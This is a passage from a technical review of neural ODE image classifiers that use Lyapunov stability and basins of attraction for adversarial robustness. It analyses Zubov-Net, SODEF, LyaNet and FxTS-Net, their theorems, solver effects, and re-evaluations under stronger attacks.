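| Full Zubov-Net | 91.3% | 75.2% |

The consistency loss accounts for a little over one point on corrupted images. This could come from better-matched basins or from smoother dynamics in general. A more direct test would run the trained equation from many starting states until it settles, and count how often the equilibrium it reaches belongs to the class with the smallest W_i at the start.

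### Building the basin into the equation

Instead of penalizing violations of Zubov's equation, one can construct f so that it always holds. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, do this for an equilibrium at the origin. They start with an arbitrary network f₀ and a learned function V that is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and has no other point where its gradient vanishes. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of ∇V. The final right-hand side is

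f = f₀ − v(vᵀf₀) − vω(1 − V²),

where ω is a third learned function, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. The second term removes the part of f₀ that would change V, and the last term replaces it with a prescribed rate:

∇V · f = −‖∇V‖ω(1 − V²).

V falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises where it is above 1. The basin is therefore exactly the set where V < 1, for any values of the weights. Unlike W in Zubov-Net, V can exceed 1, so the basin has a true boundary. The basin also need not be convex.

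The equation dz/dt = −z + z³ fits this form. With V = z² and ω = |z|/(1 + z²), the last term is −z(1 − z²), which equals the whole right-hand side. In one dimension f₀ plays no role, because the state cannot move without changing V.

Harting and colleagues prove that the construction can approximate any sufficiently smooth equation with an exponentially stable equilibrium, on any compact part of its basin. The proof assumes that the networks for f₀, V and ω can each approximate every function allowed in that role. This is known for the f₀ network but is still an open question for the V and ω networks they use.

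They apply the method to learning an unknown system from sampled trajectories. If a trajectory starts outside the current region and later enters it, the region is too small, and training lowers V at the starting point. If a trajectory starts inside and later leaves, training raises V at its starting point. The tests use three systems with two-dimensional states: two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, run backward in time, and a model of two connected power generators. The baseline is a standard sum-of-squares method that searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function.

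| System | Accuracy, learned basin | Accuracy, sum of squares | Precision, learned basin | Precision, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 98.8% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 97.9% | 84.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Power generators | 96.5% | 64.8% | 96.7% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of starting points that the method correctly places inside or outside the true basin. Precision is the share of points placed inside that are actually in the basin. The sum-of-squares estimate never includes a point outside the true basin, but it needs the exact equations, and for the power generators it finds only about a tenth of the points in the basin.

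The few percent of errors in the learned basins arise because the learned equation differs from the real system. In a classifier, the learned equation itself processes the images, with no real system to approximate, so its basin would be known without error, unlike in SODEF, LyaNet or Zubov-Net. But a classifier needs at least one equilibrium per class, and Harting and colleagues leave the case of several equilibria open. An obvious extension would apply the construction separately in one region per class. The regions would have to remain disjoint during training, and features in the gaps between them would have no guarantee.

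### From two dimensions to hundreds

If an equation doesn't have its basin built in, a learned estimate of the basin needs a separate proof. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to solve Zubov's equation, then uses an automated solver to find a sublevel set on which the network is provably a valid Lyapunov function. In theory the level should be close to 1, but in many of the paper's examples only much lower levels could be verified. Small networks are easier to verify, but larger ones fit the solution better, and the solver is often slow on systems with many dimensions. *LyZNet* (2024) implements this approach as a software tool. It uses the Jacobian to prove stability near the equilibrium, then uses the learned function to prove that states farther out reach that neighborhood.

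Training can also be designed to enlarge a basin. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) trains a controller, which influences the system's dynamics, together with a Lyapunov function. Its basins have 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. These factors can be misleading for a classifier, because in many dimensions volume is a poor measure of how far a state can be pushed without leaving the basin. In a 640-dimensional feature space, stretching a basin by 1.9% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 150,000.

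## How large are the basins when measured in input space?

An attacker changes pixels, so the size of a basin in feature space matters only relative to how far a pixel change can move the features. No pixel change smaller than m/L can cause a misclassification, where m is the distance in feature space from the image's features to the edge of the region that yields the right label, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report m/L for a trained model. Measurements on ordinary image networks suggest that it can fall far below the usual perturbation budgets, even if every equilibrium is stable and has a wide basin.

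### From feature space to pixels

In SODEF, Zubov-Net and the designs with planted attractors, the image determines the ODE's initial state. Let h be the feature extractor and φ_T the flow map, which sends each initial state to the state at time T. Let D_y be the decision region of class y, the set of final states labeled y. An image x gets label y exactly when φ_T(h(x)) lies in D_y.

Let R_y be the set of starting states that the flow map sends into the decision region D_y. When T is large, R_y consists of the basins of the equilibria in D_y, apart from thin zones along the borders. To change the label, the attacker has to push the features h(x) out of R_y. In input space, this means moving the image x out of the set of images whose features lie in R_y.

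Changing the image by δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. If m is the distance from h(x) to the nearest state outside R_y, the features stay inside whenever L‖δ‖ < m. Every perturbation with

‖δ‖ < m/L

therefore leaves the label unchanged. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves the same rule for any classifier that works on the output of an embedding network. The proof needs the constant L only in the neighborhood of the image, which helps, because a network can be much less sensitive near a given image than at its worst point anywhere.

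The true safe distance can exceed m/L, because the extractor may magnify changes less in the direction of the nearest border, or no image may have the features found there. SA-nODE starts the equation from the image itself, so L equals 1 and distances in the state space are pixel distances. This argument does not apply to LyaNet, where the image changes the equation rather than the starting state. LyaNet's Theorem 3 covers that case.

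Neither m nor L is informative alone. If we double every feature and rescale the equation and the final layer to match, both m and L double, but every label and every safe distance in input space stays the same. A basin with a radius of 10 in feature space can therefore be very large or very small in input space.

### Zubov-Net's radius

Proposition 6 in the Zubov-Net paper is an instance of this bound. For an image x with label y, Luo and colleagues define the radius

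ε* = (1 − W_y(h(x))) / (L_φ L_W),

where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the extractor and L_W that of the learned function W_y. A perturbation δ raises W_y at the starting state by at most L_φ L_W ‖δ‖, so W_y stays below 1 if ‖δ‖ < ε*. The part (1 − W_y)/L_W is a lower bound on the distance m to the edge of the intended basin, and dividing by L_φ converts it to pixels.

The proposition assumes a consistency loss of exactly zero, which no Zubov-Net with two or more classes can reach. Its conclusion, that the attacked image's final state lies in the region where W_y < 1, is also trivial for the functions that Luo and colleagues use, because that region contains every state.

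A lower level repairs the result. Choose ρ < 1 so that the regions W_i < ρ of different classes do not overlap, and suppose that W_y decreases along trajectories wherever W_y = ρ. A trajectory that starts inside the region of class y then cannot leave it. Inside, W_y is smaller than every other W_i, so y wins. The guaranteed radius becomes

(ρ − W_y(h(x))) / (L_φ L_W).

The simplest function that Zubov-Net's formula allows is W_y = 1 − e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the equilibrium. Its steepest slope is about 0.61, and for ρ = 0.99 the region has a radius of 3.03. If an image's features lie exactly at the equilibrium, the guaranteed distance to the edge in feature space is 1.63, about half the true distance. At r = 2, the guaranteed distance is 0.21 and the true distance is 1.03. With an extractor constant of 20, these guarantees shrink to ℓ2 radii of 0.08 and 0.01 in pixel space,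 compared with the usual budget of 0.5. Luo and colleagues give no value of L_φ or ε* for their trained networks.

### A worked example with 3,072 pixels

The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, and their basins are separated by 0. Suppose the starting state is a single feature of a CIFAR-10 image, z₀ = w·x, where w holds one weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Suppose also that ‖w‖₂ = 20 and that the weights all have the same magnitude, about 0.36, but can be positive or negative.

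A clean cat image with z₀ = 1 starts on a stable equilibrium whose basin contains every positive number. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does best by moving the image along w, which changes the feature by 20 per unit of distance. The feature therefore reaches the basin's boundary at 0 when the image has moved 1/20 = 0.05, a tenth of the usual budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker shifts every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Together, these shifts move the feature by 3,072 × 0.36 × ε ≈ 1,109ε, so it reaches the border at ε ≈ 0.0009, or 0.23/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 35 times larger and would let the attacker push the feature from 1 to about −34.

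A shift of 0.23/255 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If the attacked image has to use whole levels, the attacker can get the same result by changing 707 of the 3,072 values by one level each. To withstand a shift of 8/255 with the clean feature still at 1, the extractor would need ‖w‖₂ below 0.58.

### What the equation can change

Convergence to ±1 does not change these radii, because z(T) always has the same sign as z₀. The equation can increase a radius only by moving the border, as in the earlier case of a final layer that outputs "cat" only above 0.5. Without the equation, a cat at 1 has an ℓ2 radius of 0.025 and a dog at −1 has one of 0.075. At T = 5, the border is at 0.004, so both radii are close to 0.05. Lowering the final layer's threshold to 0 would have had the same effect. The two radii add up to 0.1 wherever the border lies between these two features, so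 moving it enlarges one radius only by shrinking the other.

With many features, the equation can also bend the border, which a linear final layer cannot do. Bending it could move the border farther from many images at once, but ordinary layers can bend it too.

### Stretching at the border

How much the equation shrinks or magnifies a small difference depends on the starting state. Differentiating the exact solution for z(T) gives the stretching factor,

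dz(T)/dz₀ = e^(−2T) / (z₀² + (1 − z₀²)e^(−2T))^(3/2).

This equals e^(−2T) at ±1 and e^T at 0. At T = 5, a small difference at the border has grown 148-fold. After multiplying by the extractor's factor of 20, we find that the final state there changes at a rate of almost 3,000 per unit of ℓ2 change in the image.

Researchers in dynamical systems express such growth as a rate, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. With several features, it is

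λ(T, z₀) = (1/T) ln ‖J‖,

where J is the Jacobian of the flow map at z₀ and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any small difference. A positive exponent means that some small differences have grown by time T, and a negative one means that all of them have shrunk.

| Start z₀ | Stretching factor at T = 1 | Stretching factor at T = 5 | Exponent at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 148 | 1.00 |
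| 0.01 | 2.72 | 25.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 0.045 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.00036 | −1.58 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.000045 | −2.00 |

The states −1 and 1 never move, so the interval between them keeps its length of 2, and the stretching factor averages exactly 1 across it. Stronger shrinking over most of the interval therefore requires stronger stretching in the rest. At T = 1, the equation magnifies differences within 0.39 of the border. At T = 5, it magnifies them only within 0.035 of the border, but much more strongly.

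Any classifier of this kind must stretch some distances, because it moves classes such as cats and dogs further apart. If two features start a distance d apart and end a distance D apart, the flow map must stretch by a factor of at least D/d somewhere on the line between them, which makes it sensitive to small changes there.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, observed this pattern in trained models. They used a toy dataset of 4,000 points that form two interlocking crescents in the plane, and ran the equations until T = 10. In two neural ODEs with quite different structures, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the decision boundary. The match was not exact because the exponents leave out the final linear layer.

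They then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole run, the trajectories became shorter, but the boundary hardly changed because the final layer compensated. When it covered only the early part, the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary became wider, without much loss of accuracy on clean points.

A wider band should reduce confident mistakes and may help users detect attacks, but it does not by itself move the boundary away from the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer report no accuracy under attack and leave images to future work. A high exponent can locate a boundary, but it does not give an image's distance from it. In the running example, the exponent at the border is 1 for every T, whether ‖w‖₂ is 20 or 0.5, but the cat's ℓ2 radius is 0.05 in the first case and 2 in the second.

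### A limit no equation can pass

The extractor sets an upper limit on robustness. Let x be a cat image and x′ a dog image, and suppose that there are perturbations δ and δ′ within the budget such that

h(x + δ) = h(x′ + δ′).

If the extractor maps the ε-balls around two differently labeled images to overlapping sets, an attacker can perturb both images so that the equation starts from the same state. Both then get the same label, so at least one of the two images is misclassified. This holds for every differential equation, T and final layer.

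In the running example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the cat's feature anywhere between 1 − 20ε and 1 + 20ε, and the dog's anywhere between −1 − 20ε and −1 + 20ε. The two intervals meet at ε = 0.05. The border at 0 already gives both images this radius, so no other equation could give both a larger one. That would require a different extractor that reduces ‖w‖₂ while keeping the two features apart.

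Researchers could look for such overlaps without running the equation. They would perturb a cat image and a dog image, using gradient steps to bring their features as close together as possible. Vanishing gradients in the equation could not cause this search to miss a vulnerability. An exact match is unlikely, but if the features came very close, the equation could separate the two images only by stretching the remaining gap enormously.

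If no two images with different labels have overlapping sets, some classifier of the features could be robust at that budget. The equation may still fail to produce such a classifier, as ConsNODE did when one class formed a ring around the other.

### How sensitive are trained networks?

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers. As with LyaNet, a useful value is hard to find, because the product of the layers' constants is usually far too high.

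Residual networks show how quickly the product grows. Each block computes x + φ(x), and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus the constant of φ. A residual network with 110 layers has 54 such blocks. If φ has a constant of 0.56 in each block, the product is 1.56^54, or more than 20 billion. The network could reach this value only if the most sensitive directions of all 54 blocks lined up.

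Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared such products with the sensitivity they could find near actual images. They searched by gradient ascent within an ℓ2 distance of 0.15. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-110, an ordinary residual network, and LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Noise added to training images (standard deviation) | Local estimate | Product of layer constants |
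|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.34 × 10^10 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10^12 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10^9 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10^11 |
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because they cover whole classifiers, while a feature extractor alone may behave differently, and because the local estimates are not upper bounds. If an extractor had a local constant of 235, the bound m/L would reach a radius of 0.15 only for features at least 35 units from the border. The value of 20 in the running example is close to those of ResNet-110 with moderate training noise, though the comparison is fair only if the outputs have a similar scale.

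Training with noise reduced the estimate of ResNet-110's local Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 60. The safe distance need not grow by as much, since a less sensitive network may also place the features of different classes closer together. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features has a Lipschitz constant of zero but cannot tell the classes apart.

For larger images, the known bounds are much higher. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports upper bounds between about 52,500 and 195,600 for 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet, depending on the training method. Even with the lowest bound, features would have to be more than 26,000 units from the border to guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method lowered the bound for a convolutional network from 35.45 to 13.58.

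The safe distance also depends on how the images are normalized. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.2 before passing the image to the extractor. According to a theorem in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), the Lipschitz constant for raw pixels can be as large as the constant for normalized pixels divided by the smallest standard deviation. For SODEF, this is a factor of five, so if L is measured on normalized images, the safe distance in raw pixels may be only a fifth as large.

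Some direct evidence suggests that a less sensitive extractor helps. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* combines its Lipschitz penalty with a classifier that compares each image's features with those of typical examples. On MNIST, this model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while all models without the penalty essentially collapsed. This result is empirical and does not guarantee robustness.

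### Perturbing the features directly

Kang and colleagues concede that an exact bound for SODEF is hard to derive. They tested the part of the network after the extractor separately by applying a single-step gradient attack to the features z(0) instead of the image. At ε = 0.5, SODEF had 59.9% accuracy, a plain neural ODE had 18.5%, and a network without a differential equation had zero. Kang and colleagues do not name the dataset for this test in their supplement.

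The result is evidence that SODEF's equation tolerates larger changes to its features, at least against a weak attack. The image change needed to produce a given feature change depends on the extractor. In the running example, where the extractor's Lipschitz constant is 20, an attacker could shift the feature by 0.5 with an ℓ2 change of 0.025 to the image. If the constant were 0.5, the same shift would require a change of at least 1.

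Comparing the models has a similar problem if each has its own trained extractor, as in the main experiments. A model whose features are twice as large can withstand twice the feature perturbation without being any more robust to changes in the image. Dividing ε by the typical distance between features of different classes would make the comparison fairer. Reporting the smallest image change that produces each feature shift would directly show how large the basins are in input space.

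Another experiment in the supplement separates the contributions of the equation and the extractor somewhat better. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, Kang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a pretrained extractor. Adding SODEF raised accuracy under PGD from 2.4% to 17.3%. Since most of the extractor stayed the same, the gain must come mainly from the layers after it, which either moved the borders to better places or made the attack less effective. When they trained the whole extractor together with the equation, accuracy rose further, to 22.4%. They suggest that the frozen extractor may not have spread its features widely enough.

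## What does stability guarantee when the equation is solved for a finite time?

Asymptotic stability describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but LyaNet and Zubov-Net solve their equations only up to T = 1, and SODEF usually up to T = 5. Even if an image's features start in the right basin, the state may still be far from the equilibrium when the final layer reads it. That state is also approximate, because a numerical solver computes it in steps.

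### Starts near the border converge last

In the running example, dz/dt = z − z³, we can solve the formula for z(T) for the time at which a positive start z₀ reaches a level q:

t = ½ ln[ q²(1 − z₀²) / ((1 − q²)z₀²) ].

| Start z₀ | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 |

For small z₀, the time to reach 0.9 is about ln(1/z₀) + 0.73, so a starting point ten times closer to the border takes about 2.3 time units longer. Only starting points above 0.60 reach 0.9 by T = 1, but all those above 0.014 do by T = 5.

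The logarithm appears because z³ is negligible near the border, where the distance to 0 grows like e^t. If the growth rate at the border is λ instead of 1, the delay is about ln(1/z₀)/λ. The delay depends on the equation at the border, whereas SODEF's penalties act at the features of clean images. If an attack pushes the features almost to the border, the state therefore converges especially late.

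Late convergence does not always cause an error. If the final layer's threshold lies exactly on the border, the label is right at any T. If the threshold is elsewhere, such as the 0.5 considered earlier, a larger T shrinks the mislabeled zone next to the border but does not remove it. Kang and colleagues argue that perturbations fade for "large enough T" but do not derive a value for T. SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack jumps between T = 6 and T = 8, though convergence is not the only possible cause.

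### A time limit that does not depend on the start

Under the exponential condition dW/dt ≤ −κW, the guaranteed time to bring W from W₀ down to w is ln(W₀/w)/κ. This grows without limit as W₀ increases, and the condition does not guarantee that W ever reaches zero. Fixed-time stability requires more:

dW/dt ≤ −aW^p − bW^q, with 0 < p < 1 < q and a, b > 0.

When W is large, the second term dominates and brings W down to 1 within a time of 1/(b(q − 1)), however large W was initially. Once W is below 1, the first term brings it to zero within another 1/(a(1 − p)). The sum of these two times bounds the settling time for every starting point.

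Luo and colleagues use this condition in FxTS-Net, with p = 1 − 1/μ and q = 1 + 1/μ for some μ > 1. These powers give a sharper bound. With s = W^(1/μ), the condition becomes

ds/dt ≤ −(a + bs²)/μ,

and integrating from infinity down to zero gives a settling time of at most μπ/(2√(ab)). The table compares the guaranteed times to reach W = 0.01 under an exponential condition with κ = 5 and under FxTS-Net's best setting, μ = 2, a = 1 and b = 10.

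| Starting value of W | Exponential | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 2.76 | 0.80 |

The condition helps trajectories that start far from the equilibrium, but it cannot speed up those that start near a border between basins. Suppose an equation has targets at 1 and −1 and must meet the condition on each side of 0, with W equal to half the squared distance to the target. At z = 0, W is ½ for both targets. In FxTS-Net's best setting, a continuous f would then need f(0) ≥ 4.24 for the target at 1 and f(0) ≤ −4.24 for the target at −1, which is impossible.

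The same obstacle exists in higher dimensions. A state on the border between two basins never reaches either equilibrium. Because solutions depend continuously on the starting state, states that start close enough to this one stay near its trajectory for as long as we like. So no single settling time holds for every state in a basin that has a border.

### How FxTS-Net trains for a deadline

FxTS-Net avoids this conflict because, as in LyaNet, the image changes the equation rather than the starting state, so each image's equation needs only one target. The conflict still arises between images, because if we gradually change a cat image into a dog image, the final state also changes gradually, and for some image along the way it lies between the two targets. A time limit that holds for every starting state is also less useful than it sounds, since all trajectories start at the same state.

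At each sampled state, training penalizes

max{0, ∇W · f + aW^(1−1/μ) + bW^(1+1/μ)},

where W = ½‖z − z*‖² and z* is the target. Luo and colleagues sample five times along each of 102 noisy trajectories per image, and add the usual classification loss. The noise can be up to 1.2 times as long as the feature vector itself. They tested six settings of μ, a and b, and in each one the bound μπ/(2√(ab)) is within 1% of the integration time, T = 1.

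According to their Theorem 3.1, the state reaches z* within that bound if the penalty is zero along the trajectory. However, the stability condition conflicts with their assumption that the networks are Lipschitz. For μ = 2 and a = 1, the state has to approach z* at a speed of at least 0.71, however close it is. So f must point in opposite directions on opposite sides of z*, with a magnitude of at least 0.71, which requires a jump at z*. For μ > 2, f can be continuous but needs an infinite slope at z*.

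This matters little for classification, which only requires the state to get close to z*. If f is zero at z* and has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the condition must fail within 0.71/ℓ of z*, but it can still bring the state to that distance on time.

The choice of target is a bigger problem. The training algorithm finds z* by taking three gradient steps from the trajectory's endpoint z(1), and each step has length ⅔‖z(1)‖, however low the classification loss already is. With two classes and a linear output layer, all three steps point in the same direction, so the target lies 2‖z(1)‖ beyond the endpoint. The state cannot reach this target, so the penalty cannot be zero unless the state ends where it started. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, although training still pushes the state quickly toward a lower classification loss.

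### FxTS-Net's robustness theorem

Theorem 3.2 follows the same argument as LyaNet's. A perturbation of size ε changes dW/dt by at most Lε, where L is the product of the Lipschitz constants of W, f and the feature extractor. Hence

dW/dt ≤ −aW^(1−1/μ) − bW^(1+1/μ) + Lε.

W falls until the first two terms no longer outweigh the third. In the best setting with Lε = 1, this happens at W ≈ 0.154. The theorem's formula gives W < 0.187 by time 0.58 from any starting point.

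The theorem then bounds the output error by 0.187 times the output layer's Lipschitz constant. This last step is wrong because W is half the squared distance to the target, not the distance. The state can be up to √(2 × 0.187) ≈ 0.61 from the target, so the correct bound is more than three times as large.

For small perturbations, the fixed-time condition gives a stronger guarantee than the exponential one. With Lε = 0.01, the state ends up about 0.014 from the target, compared with 0.063 for an exponential condition on the same W with κ = 5. But this advantage depends on a strong pull very close to the target, which a Lipschitz network cannot provide. Luo and colleagues also give no value for L, so the theorem yields no numerical radius for their trained networks.

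### Does the deadline improve accuracy?

On clean CIFAR-10 images, Luo and colleagues report 83.8% accuracy for FxTS-Net, 82.5% for LyaNet and 82.4% for an ordinary neural ODE. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 60.9%, 59.5% and 58.7%. They also report lower error under gradient attacks. However, FxTS-Net's CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 83.8% across the six settings, so most of its lead depends on choosing the best setting.

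FxTS-Net lost this lead in the later Zubov-Net experiments, where Luo and colleagues trained the models with a different optimizer and for more epochs. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.5%, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary neural ODE. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it was 49.4%, compared with 52.2%. A fixed-time penalty therefore does not reliably improve clean accuracy and may reduce it.

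### Stopping early

If the loss falls quickly, the classifier can stop before T and still give a good answer. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 test images by plotting the loss the classifier would have had if it had stopped at each earlier time. In both architectures they tried, the loss fell much faster with LyaNet's training than with ordinary training. In a similar comparison by Luo and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, FxTS-Net also converged faster than an ordinary neural ODE.

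This is good evidence that Lyapunov training changes the whole trajectory and not just its endpoint, and it could save computation. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because LyaNet's test leaves out misclassified images and attacked ones. The test may therefore miss many of the cases near a decision boundary, where convergence should be slowest.

### When the solver changes the equation

The theorems concern exact solutions, and a solver with coarse steps can behave differently. For example, the exact solution of dz/dt = −z decays like e^(−t), while Euler's method with step size s multiplies the state by 1 − s at each step. With s = 1, Euler's method reaches the equilibrium in one step, when the exact solution is still at 37% of its starting distance. With s = 1.5, the state changes sign at every step, so trajectories cross, which exact ones cannot do. With s above 2, the computed state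 moves away from the equilibrium even though the equilibrium is stable.

A model can come to rely on such errors during training. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with various step sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic datasets, then tested them with other solvers. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more precise solver. Below a critical training step size, which differed between datasets, the choice of test solver no longer mattered. In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), a model trained with Euler's method to predict a physical system's motion also became less accurate as the time step shrank.

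A model that fails this test is a residual network tied to one step size, so stability theorems about its differential equation do not apply to what it computes. To prevent this, Ott and colleagues compare the training solver with a more precise one every 50 training steps and reduce the solver's step size if accuracy drops.

In one of their synthetic tasks, a particle slides with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and its class is the valley where it comes to rest. The true equation has an attractor for each class. The trained neural ODE classified well by pushing the classes into different regions, but its equation had no such attractors.

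Some equations avoid the problem. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) separates the total error into the error of the learned equation and the error of the solver. It proves that, for any desired accuracy, there is a network that achieves it at every step size below some threshold. The threshold depends on the network and the integration time, so each trained classifier still needs its own check.

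### What a tolerance of 0.1 means

An adaptive solver chooses its own step sizes. It typically accepts a step if the estimated error is below an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance times the size of the state. Luo and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.1 when training Zubov-Net and to 0.001 for validation.

In the running example, a solver with both tolerances at 0.1 may make an error of 0.11 in a step from z = 0.1, enough to move the state to −0.01, in the other basin. With both tolerances at 0.001, the permitted error is 0.0011, which could push only states within about 0.001 of the border across it. Actual errors are often much smaller than the tolerance. The equation also shrinks errors made well inside a basin, as it does other perturbations there, but it amplifies errors near the border. A loose tolerance therefore barely weakens the claim that states deep in a basin converge,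 but it leaves the position of the border uncertain.

Zubov-Net's 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is reassuring if it comes from the validation setting, because the network then works with a more precise solver than the one used in training. Loose tolerances can also make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier robust, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

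### Comparing solvers under attack

Kang and colleagues tested SODEF with five solvers on CIFAR-10, under a single-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1. Accuracy ranged from 68.05% with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method to 70.86% with the midpoint method. Euler's method, the crudest of the five, gave 70.22%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 95.0% and 95.2%.

The spread of 2.8 points is small next to SODEF's lead of almost 23 points over an ordinary neural ODE under the same attack, so SODEF's result does not seem to depend on a particular solver. The steps were also fairly fine. Euler's method took 100 steps of 0.05 to reach T = 5, and steps of that size preserve the stability of any equilibrium whose eigenvalues are real and between −40 and 0. But the attack was weak, and Kang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model for each solver. If they did, the comparison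 does not rule out the dependence on step size that Ott and colleagues found.

Other models are more sensitive to the solver's settings. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that robust accuracy on MNIST varied with the step size, and even between Runge–Kutta methods of the same order with different coefficients.

### LyaNet's coarse time steps

Numerical error may also explain why LyaNet's trajectory-sampled variant did not become more robust. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues trained it with the architecture from *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, its error under an ℓ∞ attack was 91.0%, compared with 88.8% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

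The suspected coarse time steps would matter because LyaNet's robustness theorem requires the loss to fall at the required rate at every moment, not just from one check to the next. For example, if the loss must fall by 10% per step, it could rise from 2.0 to 2.5 and then fall to 1.8 between two checks without any penalty. During the rise, the theorem's condition fails, so the theorem no longer limits how much an attack can add to the loss.

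Repeating the training with finer steps would test this explanation, but Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report no such experiment. One could instead prove robustness for the computed steps, since similar stability theorems exist for discrete-time systems. With a fixed step size, such a proof would cover the classifier exactly as it runs.

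## Do the reported robust accuracies survive stronger attacks?

The reported robust accuracies mostly do not survive stronger attacks. SODEF, LyaNet and Zubov-Net do well against attacks that follow the model's own gradients, but other attacks remove most of the advantage. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked SODEF with adversarial images computed on its underlying network and found it no more robust than that network alone. At a budget of 16/255, Zubov-Net keeps 59% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack but only 7% under AutoAttack.

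### What SODEF's designers reported

Kang and colleagues tested SODEF with AutoAttack on two datasets. On CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 budget, SODEF kept 79.10% accuracy, while none of the comparison networks kept more than 4.06%. On CIFAR-10, they added SODEF to a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. Adding SODEF raised accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% with an ℓ2 budget.

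The CIFAR-100 figure would be extraordinary if it reflected real robustness. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, although the two perturbation budgets aren't directly comparable because they use different norms. The CIFAR-10 claim is more modest and easier to check, because the same feature extractor can be run with and without the differential equation.

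### Attacking the network underneath

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses that run an iterative computation on every test image. SODEF does this by solving its neural ODE numerically. They tested the version of SODEF built on TRADES, using the original code and an integration time of T = 5.

Kang and colleagues had already tried a transfer attack on this model, running AutoAttack on the TRADES network and giving the resulting images to SODEF. In the 2022 re-evaluation, this attack left SODEF with 60.9% accuracy on 1,000 test images. The attack was weak for two reasons. First, AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if it finds no successful perturbation or if the network already misclassifies the clean image. It found no successful perturbation for 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the images SODEF received were clean. Second, AutoAttack does not try to make a wrong prediction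 more confident once it has found one. A perturbation may therefore only just cross the TRADES network's decision boundary, and a small difference in SODEF's boundary can make it fail.

Croce and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They ran it on the TRADES network for every image, with 100 steps and three loss functions, and kept increasing the loss after the predicted label had changed. They counted an image as broken if SODEF misclassified any of the resulting perturbed images.

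| Budget | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, original transfer attack | With SODEF, APGD transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

SODEF's deficits of 1.7 and 0.9 points are 17 and 9 images out of 1,000, too few to show that the equation makes the network weaker. But they are hard to reconcile with the reported gains of four and eight points. SODEF's true robustness may be lower than 52.2%, because that number comes from a single attack that doesn't use SODEF's equation, whereas the TRADES network was tested against all of AutoAttack. SODEF also doubles the time needed to classify an image.

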